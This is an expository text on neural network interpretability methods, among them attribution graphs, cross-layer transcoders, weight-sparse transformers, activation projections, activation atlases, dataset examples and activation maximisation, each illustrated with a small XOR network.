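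For interacting units that are several layers apart, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights along each path between them and added the products, ignoring the nonlinear functions in between. These "expanded weights" can make a unit easier to understand. For example, one unit responds to a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, and takes its input from several units that compare colour with black and white. Expanding the weights by one more layer showed that together these input units detect an absence of colour in the centre.

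Expanded weights can also hide a connection completely. Some units detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. A fine-texture unit excites such a detector in one case and inhibits it in the other, and the two effects cancel. In the XOR network, the expanded weight from a to y is zero, as the signed sum was, even though y depends on a.

These drawings show the network's real weights, which are the same for every input, but they cover only a small part of the network. Voss and colleagues usually chose the largest weights and did not know how much the many small ones contribute in total. They also did not intervene on the units they drew, so their interpretation of a connection depends on the images representing the units correctly.

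### Replacing units with sparse features

Language models are harder to draw this way, partly because many of their units seem to respond to several unrelated things, though researchers disagree about how many units do. Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small one-hidden-layer network that processes each token separately.

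Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units are called features, and there are millions of them, but only a few are active at once. The transcoder works as follows:

1. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. Its activation equals its total input if that exceeds a threshold, and is otherwise zero.
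2. The feature multiplies its activation by learned output weights and adds the results to the estimated MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty is what makes the features sparse.

Ameisen and colleagues label a feature mostly by reading dataset examples that activate it. In an 18-layer model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average.

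Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". Its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model for 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. This match rate is too low for the replacement model to explain a given answer, so each prompt also gets its own local replacement model. The local model uses fixed attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model, and adds error terms to correct for the transcoder's errors.

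On that prompt, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

### Drawing one prompt

An attribution graph shows how features in the local replacement model affect each other on a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. The line from a source s to a target t has the value

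A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, w is a single number, and the lines into a feature add up to its total input, apart from any constant.

The XOR network needs no transcoder, since its units already have clear meanings, so the same formula can be applied to it directly. With activations rounded to whole numbers, two of its inputs give:

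| | input (0, 1) | input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a → h1 | 0 | 20 |
| b → h1 | 20 | 20 |
| a → h2 | 0 | 20 |
| b → h2 | 20 | 20 |
| h1 → y | 20 | 20 |
| h2 → y | 0 | −20 |
| bias of y | −10 | −10 |
| total input to y | 10 | −10 |

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features. For the input (0, 1), the graph omits h2 and shows only the path b → h1 → y, which would look the same in a network that computes OR. But y is on partly because h2 is off. Setting h2 to 0 would change nothing for this input, but setting it to 1 would switch y off.

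Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when studying why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", much as one would compare the two columns above.

Even without inactive features, a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. Pruning starts by estimating how much each node influences the output. The program takes the absolute value of every line and divides it by the total for all lines into the same target. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

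B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

where I is the identity matrix. The calculation resembles Garson's formula but does not lose the later weights. In the earlier example where the formula as Tzeng and Ma printed it gave each input 50%, input a now gets 89% of the influence, if both inputs are 1 and the hidden units are ReLUs.

The program keeps the most influential nodes and lines. How many to keep is a compromise between size and completeness. Ameisen and colleagues use a "completeness score", which is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from parts shown in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. For one prompt, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

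In the last step, the researchers group related features by hand. For example, on a prompt whose answer is the acronym "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers merge them into one "supernode" because only the initial D matters for the answer. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in the paper therefore partly reflect the researchers' interpretation.

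*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features. It tests the groups by comparing interventions on them with interventions on random features from the same layers, to check whether changing any features in those layers would have a similar effect. By contrast, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to a model that also takes images, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

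### How faithful attribution graphs are

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" connects to "Texas" features, which connect to "Austin" together with "capital" features. The graph also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

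A graph of a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not be expected to name the capital of California.

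Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The intervention method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that effects on features before that layer have to agree with the graph's direct lines, so these effects don't test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues put more trust in changes to the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

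Predictions from the graphs are sometimes wrong in detail. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, separate groups of features track the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the answer was 91.

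Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. Short paths in an attribution graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

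The cross-layer design makes paths shorter but somewhat less faithful to the original model. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it would miss any interaction the original model has between the Copenhagen and Denmark features along that chain.

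Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. A major reason for failure is that the method takes the model's attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Attention is the crucial step in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, so the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it found that 1945 was right.

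Ameisen and colleagues also tried to draw connections that hold for every prompt. They found large weights between features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect in practice. When they included only features active on two-digit additions, most of the remaining connections made sense. For language in general, they found the connections hard to understand.

Other groups can now make such graphs, for instance with the open-source library *circuit-tracer*. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports a completeness of 0.95 on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. It also reports a replacement score of 0.8, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. Both scores measure how much the features account for within the graph, not whether the original model uses the same steps.

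*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) ran a stricter test on an image model by replacing its MLPs with transcoders. Performance stayed close to the original model's when only the MLPs in late layers were replaced, but fell when those in every layer were replaced for all parts of the image. Cross-layer transcoders did about as well as separate transcoders for each layer, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found the cross-layer version better on every measure they compared.

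### Training networks with few connections

An attribution graph has to simplify a network that wasn't designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers at OpenAI in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

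The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. Each node in a circuit is a single unit, a single channel of attention, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream, and each line between nodes is one nonzero weight.

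To leave a node out of the circuit, they freeze it at its mean activation over the training data, which they call mean ablation. In the XOR network, the mean of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25. Freezing it there gives y a total input of 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 for (1, 1), so the network gets that case wrong and h2 has to stay in the circuit. Tzeng and Ma's method, which uses the activations for an average input, would have marked h2 as unimportant. If the task contained only the other three inputs, though, the network would still get all of them right with h2 frozen, and the search would drop h2. The resulting circuit would be correct for the task but misrepresent what the network does in general.

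Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models with a similar loss (average prediction error) on the training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in the whole network, including these nine, so a person could check the others too.

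Some circuits are less self-contained. A model determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and comparing the result with a threshold. The main parts of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some components that the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217.

Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to make predictions, which they tested on the full, unpruned model. If the circuit takes an average, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and this happened. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect, and it made the model close a simple list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are stronger evidence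 for the circuit than a good score after pruning, because nobody had used the mistakes they predicted to find the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also tested the circuits by ablation. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its mean activation preserved performance on the circuit's task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it. They acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test that replaces activations outside the circuit with values from other inputs instead of their means. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced their main results but found evidence that the pruned circuits perform the task differently from the full model.

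*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses an automated pipeline built on a language model to test whether individual weights can be understood across all the training data, rather than only on one task. This is closer to the aim of the early weight diagrams, which was to give every line a meaning that holds for any input.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models can have smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They consider it unlikely that sparse models will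 ever match the most capable models.

They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. As in circuit tracing, the graph shows a substitute model, but its lines represent the substitute's actual weights and do not change from prompt to prompt.

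## Summarising activations over many inputs

A drawing can leave out the connections and show only the units' activations. To make one, a researcher feeds many inputs into a trained network and records one layer's activations for each, producing a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Comparing rows shows which inputs have similar effects on the layer, and comparing columns shows which units behave alike. Sorting a column shows which inputs activate that unit most.

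For the hidden layer of the XOR network, the table has four rows and two columns, so it can be plotted without projection. With h1 on the horizontal axis and h2 on the vertical, the four inputs fall on the three points from the PCA example, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), because the two class-1 inputs share (1, 0). The line h1 − h2 = 0.5 separates the two classes, which no straight line can do in the plane of a and b. This line is the output unit's decision boundary, where its total input, 20h1 − 20h2 − 10, is zero.

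The plot shows the regrouping that makes XOR solvable, but not which weights caused it. Raising the weight from a to h1 from 20 to 30 would not change any point's coordinates, rounded to the nearest whole number. The plot also doesn't show whether the output unit uses the regrouping. The version with exchanged biases outputs 0 for every input, even though its hidden points are a mirror image of the original ones and a line separates the classes just as well.

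In other respects the plot is more informative than a drawing of the weights. Reversing h1 changes the signs of three weights but only flips the plot, so the distances between the points stay the same. Reordering the units doesn't change these distances either. The network that solves XOR in a different way gives a different arrangement, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) at the same point and (0, 1) and (1, 0) at separate points.

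### Cluster trees and early scatter plots

Researchers cannot plot 80 axes on paper, so in the 1980s they often drew a cluster tree instead. To build the tree, a program starts with each activation vector in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one is left. The position of each join shows how far apart the two groups were.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, drew such a tree for NETtalk, the network from Hinton's survey that reads English text aloud. NETtalk takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as a "c" pronounced like a "k", they averaged the activation of each of the 80 hidden units over all the cases in 1,000 words. The tree of these averages separated vowels from consonants completely. It next divided the vowels by letter, but grouped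 the consonants by how similar they sound.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated this with three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another, but all three trees had the same hierarchy apart from some details. The tree is therefore better evidence of how this kind of network solves the task than a drawing of the weights, which depends more on the accidents of one training run.

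A tree can also hide a simple arrangement. For the XOR network, the program first joins (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are at distance 0 from each other. The two class-0 inputs are both at distance 1 from this pair, so the program chooses arbitrarily which to join next. Either way, the tree puts one class-0 input on a branch with the class-1 inputs, and a reader would not guess that a straight line separates the classes.

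Another risk of averaging before clustering arose with a network that Elman (1990) trained to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. The text had 27,354 words from a vocabulary of 29. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made "cat" more similar to "dog" than to "break". The 150 hidden units also received a copy of their own previous activations, so each hidden vector depended on the preceding words as well as the current one. Elman averaged the hidden vectors for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The tree separated verbs from nouns, animate nouns from inanimate ones, humans from animals, and food from breakable objects.

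Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could produce such a tree even without learning. "Cat" and "dog" tend to follow the same words, so their averages contain nearly the same mixture of leftover activity from those words. Elman therefore clustered all the individual vectors as well. The tree came out the same, and every occurrence of a word was on that word's branch. This addresses the concern about averaging, but a tree from the untrained network would have shown more directly what learning contributed.

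In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" in a new text with "zog", a word the network had never received, and ran the text through without further training. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so the word's position must have come from the words before it. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. Their cluster analyses showed that the hidden activations carried information about the whole path through the grammar, not just the latest symbol.

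*Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks* (Duch, 2004) uses scatter plots to show the activations of hidden units. If every activation lies between 0 and 1, each input to a network with n hidden units gives a point in an n-dimensional cube. Duch projected these points onto a flat lattice of the cube's corners. The test problems included parity, which is XOR when there are two inputs. Duch found that a network's activations could reach only some parts of the cube, depending on its parameters.

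The XOR network has the same property. Both hidden units depend only on a + b. As this sum rises from 0 to 2, h1 turns on at about 0.5 and h2 at about 1.5, so the hidden point moves along the bottom edge of the square and then up the right edge. The four-point plot is empty between the hidden points (0, 0) and (1, 0) only because it leaves out inputs such as (0.5, 0), which would land halfway, but it is empty at the centre of the square because no input can land there. A gap in an activation plot can have either cause, and readers can't tell which from the plot alone.

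Duch's earlier paper, *Coloring black boxes*, plotted the outputs of networks rather than their hidden units. With three classes, each input is shown as a point in a triangle, and each output pulls the point towards one corner. Duch used this to compare two networks that sorted wines by 13 chemical measurements. Each made one error on the training data, so their accuracy did not distinguish them, but adding 2% noise to the inputs showed that they tended to confuse different pairs of classes. The projection can hide large differences in the outputs, because the point is at the centre of the triangle whether all three are 0 or all three are 1.

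### Projecting a layer's activations

Layers with hundreds or thousands of units usually call for a projection such as t-SNE or UMAP. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied systematically what such plots can reveal. They proceeded as follows:

1. Feed 2,000 randomly chosen test images into the network.
2. Record the activation vector of one layer for each image.
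3. Project the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, which receives no class labels.
4. Colour each point by the true class of its image, and mark the images that the network misclassified.

They used three image datasets, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals). One of the two networks was fully connected, with four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs, and the other was convolutional.

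The neighbourhood hit measures how well a plot separates the classes. It is the share of each point's nearest neighbours (here, six) that belong to the same class as the point, averaged over all points. With ten equally common classes, placing the points at random would give about 10%.

| images | what the points represent | neighbourhood hit | network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | raw pixels | 89.12% | |
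| MNIST | fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% | |
| MNIST | fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN | fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% | |
| SVHN | fully connected, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% | 77.38% |
| SVHN | fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | 67% | 77.38% |
| SVHN | convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% | 93.76% |
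| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% | 79.19% |

Training improved the separation between classes on both digit datasets, and on SVHN the last hidden layer separated them better than the first. Rauber and colleagues saw the same effect of depth in most of the networks they trained.

An untrained network separated the MNIST digits only slightly worse than the raw pixels did, although researchers had expected it to do much worse. Random weights preserve much of the structure of the input, so neat clusters in a plot of hidden activations are evidence of learning only if they are clearer than the clusters in both the raw data and the untrained network.

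The neighbourhood hit also does not translate directly into accuracy. The fully connected network on SVHN and the convolutional one on CIFAR-10 are about equally accurate, but their neighbourhood hits are 67% and 53%. The XOR network makes no errors, yet its hidden layer has a neighbourhood hit of only 50% with one neighbour per point instead of six. This is because the two class-1 inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, but each class-0 input is closest to an input of the other class. (In the plane of a and b, the figure is 0%.) Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that clear separation in a plot implies an easy classification problem, but poor separation doesn't imply a difficult one. They calculated the neighbourhood hit on the two-dimensional t-SNE plot, so it includes any distortion from the projection. Repeating the calculation on the original vectors would show how much of the separation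 is in the layer itself.

In the SVHN plots, each class unexpectedly formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images and found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other light digits on dark backgrounds. They guessed that this variation made the task harder, and tested the idea by converting all the images to grey outlines, which look similar in both cases. When the networks were trained on the outlines, the double clusters disappeared and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one.

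This is a good use of a projection because the plot suggested an idea and a separate experiment tested it. The disappearance of the double clusters confirms what they represented. The gain in accuracy could have other causes, since the conversion also removed colour and overall brightness. Utrecht University's web page of the same name describes the light/dark distinction as learned by the network, but an image and its negative already have very different pixel values, so the two clusters may be left over from the input, as the digit clusters were in the untrained MNIST network.

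Conclusions about single points are less secure. Rauber and colleagues warn that t-SNE may not produce the same outliers from a different random start. Still, many of the points that lay among another class were hard to classify, such as a 3 that resembled a 5, and one of the convolutional network's two errors on a sample of training images was a mislabelled image.

The random start also makes it difficult to compare plots of different layers, because whole clusters can change places. Rauber and colleagues dealt with this by starting the projection of every layer from the finished projection of the first. They then joined each image's positions across the layers into a trail. On MNIST, the trails showed that the classes were already well separated in the first hidden layer and that later layers mostly tightened the clusters.

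### Plots in which each point is a unit

Rauber and colleagues also compared the columns of the activation table. In this plot, each point is a unit, and the distance between units i and j is

d = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between their activations over the test images. Two units that always rise and fall together have a distance of 0, as do two units that always move in opposite directions. For this plot they used multidimensional scaling, since they wanted to preserve all the distances as well as possible and not just the close neighbours.

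They then coloured each unit by how useful it was for distinguishing one class from the rest. In the untrained MNIST network, the most useful units for recognising an 8 were scattered over the plot. After training, they were close together, and the same was true of the other digits. In the SVHN network, nearly all the units fell into groups associated with particular digits. One unit associated with the digit 3 was active mainly for 3s on a light background, which made up one of the two clusters of 3s.

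Rauber and colleagues concluded that training creates groups of units that work together. The grouping is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because units that track the same class must correlate. If two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with the presence of an 8, the correlation between them must be at least 0.62. The plot shows that training produced many units that track classes. Testing whether they work together would require removing some and seeing how the network's answers change.

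In the XOR network, h1 and h2 have a correlation of 1/3 over the four inputs, so the distance between them is 2/3. Reversing h1 changes the correlation to −1/3 but leaves the distance unchanged. The network that works on another principle also has a correlation of −1/3, so this plot cannot distinguish it from the original, although the plot of inputs can.

### Activation atlases

Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018), in *DeepEyes*, point out that the plots by Rauber and colleagues cover only fully connected layers. A convolutional layer produces many activation vectors for a single image, one for each position, so each point in the DeepEyes tool represents a patch of an image instead of a whole image.

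Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, also worked with positions, and replaced the points with pictures. They made their atlases of the image classifier InceptionV1 in four steps:

1. Feed in a million training images and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. Such a vector can have 512 numbers.
2. Project the million vectors to two dimensions with UMAP.
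3. Lay a grid over the result and average the original vectors within each cell.
4. For each cell, synthesise an image that produces activations similar to the average, and label it with the class that these activations support most.

Across an atlas of a middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then legs, bare ground, and finally beaches and water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. Sand and water, which both support the class "sandbar", occupy separate areas in this layer but appear together in single cells in a later one.

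Carter and colleagues also used atlases to predict mistakes. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell that supported "great white shark" looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images, and the answer changed to the intended class in about 40% of cases. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised this to about 50%.

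These results are better evidence than the pictures alone because they come from changing the input and observing the output. But they apply only to the ten chosen patches. Carter and colleagues note that many comparisons between classes do not suggest a patch, and that patches optimised by a computer to fool a network work far more reliably.

Averaging within cells can create activations that never occur. Suppose that a projection of the XOR network's hidden layer keeps only h1 − h2. Inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) then fall in the same cell, and their average activation is (0.5, 0.5). No input can produce this activation, so a search for one would return only a partial match. Carter and colleagues note that the wrong grid size can also hide important features in the averages. They tried clustering the original vectors, which avoids averaging vectors that are close only in the projection, but preferred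 the grid because its images were easier to interpret.

Distances in an atlas need the same caution. A path across the fruit region seems to correspond to the number of fruits in the picture, but Carter and colleagues drew it on the flat map and do not know what path it follows in the original space. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, and the researchers found it hard to learn anything by comparing atlases of two slightly different networks.

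### Dataset examples and the interpretability illusion

The simplest summary of a unit is a list of the inputs that activate it most, known as dataset examples. These are real inputs, so the method needs no projection or image synthesis, but the top of the list can mislead. In the XOR network, h1 and h2 have the same top example, (1, 1), so someone who looked only at that example would take both units for AND. The next two inputs activate h1 only 0.00005 less than (1, 1) does, but their activations for h2 are close to zero.

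One remedy is to include weaker examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) collected the strongest examples for each feature they found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, along with random examples from evenly spaced levels of activation down to zero. They caution that such examples do not show how a feature affects the model's behaviour.

The choice of dataset also affects what a unit appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of Google's language model BERT, which has 768 units. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and listed the ten that most strongly activated each of a random selection of units. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and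 began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking out or handing over objects. Each list suggested a clear meaning for the unit, but the meanings had nothing in common.

To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. The results were:

| source of the ten sentences | sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
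|---|---|
| top sentences for a unit | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 units, seemed just as meaningful as single units, so finding a pattern in a unit is no evidence that the network uses that unit to represent it. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

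Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that the four sources occupy different regions of the activation space. A UMAP plot showed them as separate clusters, and a linear classifier confirmed that they were also separable in the full vectors. The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. The third is that people find patterns too readily, and some annotators reported far more than others. Outliers also contribute. In the Quora data, the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted without them.

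Some meanings did hold across all the sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into five levels by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from level to level. Within a single source, it did so for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. In all four sources, it did so for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The XOR network can produce the same illusion. If b is always 0 in a dataset, h1 is on exactly when a is 1, so it looks like a detector for a. If a is always 0 instead, h1 looks like a detector for b. Both descriptions are correct for their own dataset, but only a dataset that varies both inputs shows that h1 computes OR.

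### Maps of language-model features

Researchers now apply both dataset examples and projections to the features of language models. These features often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network similar to a transcoder, except that it reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of active features. There can be millions of features, too many for anyone to read the examples for each one.

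In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present a tool that arranges features on a map, and they apply it to 36,864 features from a small language model, SmolLM2. For each feature, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most and had another language model, GPT5-mini, write a short description. They used a third model to turn each description into a vector, then projected the vectors with a version of UMAP that has several levels of detail. Users can start from broad groups, such as punctuation or programming symbols, and zoom in on rare features inside them.

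The positions on this map reflect the wording of the descriptions, not the activations. Two features with similar descriptions will be neighbours even if they are never active together. Mistakes in the descriptions also affect the map. The instructions to GPT5-mini marked the activating words with double angle brackets, and several descriptions mention these brackets as if they were part of the original text. One small cluster consists partly of features for "placeholder markers" of this kind and may be a product of the instructions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) avoids these problems by projecting the directions in which the features act on the model, and treats the resulting UMAP plot as exploratory only.

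Automatic descriptions also need checking. A common method is to ask a language model to predict from the description where the feature will be active, and to score the description by how well the predictions fit. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested four such scores on features from two language models. Average scores changed little between datasets, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. For three of the four scores, when a different random sample of activating examples was drawn from the same dataset, the new list of the ten best-described features overlapped with the old one about as much as two random lists would. The descriptions remained similar, so comparing their wording would not have revealed the problem.

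A feature's top examples can conflict with a description that is useful in practice. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins (2026)* reports a feature described as "monetary values and financial information" that was strongly active on the marker at the start of every text, whatever its topic. Artificially increasing such features often still changed the model's output in line with their descriptions, though somewhat more erratically than for other features. The paper also reports features active on more than 90% of all tokens. A short list of top examples would show little about what these features usually respond to.

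## Finding the input that excites a unit most

Activation maximisation builds an input from scratch, so it isn't limited to examples somebody has already collected. It changes the input little by little until the chosen unit's activation stops rising. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare it to Hubel and Wiesel's work in the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a certain angle. They could only try one image after another, whereas with an artificial network a program can calculate how to change the image so that the unit responds more strongly.

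### The algorithm

The name "activation maximisation" comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Let h(x) be the activation of the chosen unit for the input x. The aim is to find

x* = the x that maximises h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and ρ is a fixed number. Without a limit on length there is often no maximum, because doubling every value in the input doubles the weighted sum that reaches a first-layer unit. The search has six steps:

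1. Fix the weights and biases at their trained values.
2. Start from noise. Erhan and colleagues gave each pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient of h(x), which is the list of rates at which h changes with each value in x.
4. Move x a small step uphill, by adding the gradient multiplied by a step size η.
5. Rescale x to length ρ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until h hardly increases any more.

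Back-propagation computes the gradient, as in training, but the backward pass goes one layer further, to the input. Activation maximisation then uses the gradient to change the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed. Researchers still use this form of gradient ascent, for instance in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

Erhan and colleagues took h to be the unit's total input, before the sigmoid. The same x maximises both the total input and the sigmoid's output, but the sigmoid is very flat far from zero, so a search on the output could barely move if it started where the unit is nearly off.

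### Units in the first hidden layer

A unit that receives the input directly needs no search. If its weights are w and its bias is c, its total input is

w · x + c = ‖w‖ ρ cos φ + c

where φ is the angle between w and x. Only φ can vary, and the cosine is largest when φ is zero, so x must point in the same direction as w:

x* = ρ w / ‖w‖

The maximising image is therefore the unit's weights, rescaled. Lecture notes from Stanford University give the same result for inputs of length at most 1, with an example network of 100 hidden units trained on 10 × 10 patches of natural images. The 100 maximising images show edges at different positions and angles. Hinton's panels for the digit network, which show each hidden unit's incoming weights, are the same kind of picture. Activation maximisation therefore shows more than a drawing of the weights only from the second hidden layer onwards.

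The formula for x* does not include the bias, so units with the same weights have the same maximiser even if their biases differ. In the XOR network, both hidden units have the weights (20, 20), so their maximiser among inputs of length 1 is (0.71, 0.71). This input gives h1 a total input of 18.3, which turns it fully on, but gives h2 a total input of −1.7, which leaves it mostly off with an activation of 0.15.

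The direction is correct for both units, because each responds most when a and b rise together. The OR and AND units differ in how far the input must go in that direction to turn them on, and the method does not show this threshold. Increasing the input's length to 1.41 does not reveal the difference either, because the maximiser is then (1, 1), which turns both units on. Printing the activation next to each image would help, but a reader would need it at several lengths to locate the threshold.

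### Network inversion

Using back-propagation to change an input is older than activation maximisation. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, used it to recover letters from sounds in a much simplified NETtalk, which had three letter positions as input and one of nine sounds as output. Williams trained the network on seven words ("can", "car", "con", "wan", "war", "was" and "won") and then fixed the weights. Given a sound, the program adjusted the input units to reduce the squared error at the output, and the most active unit in each position gave the letter.

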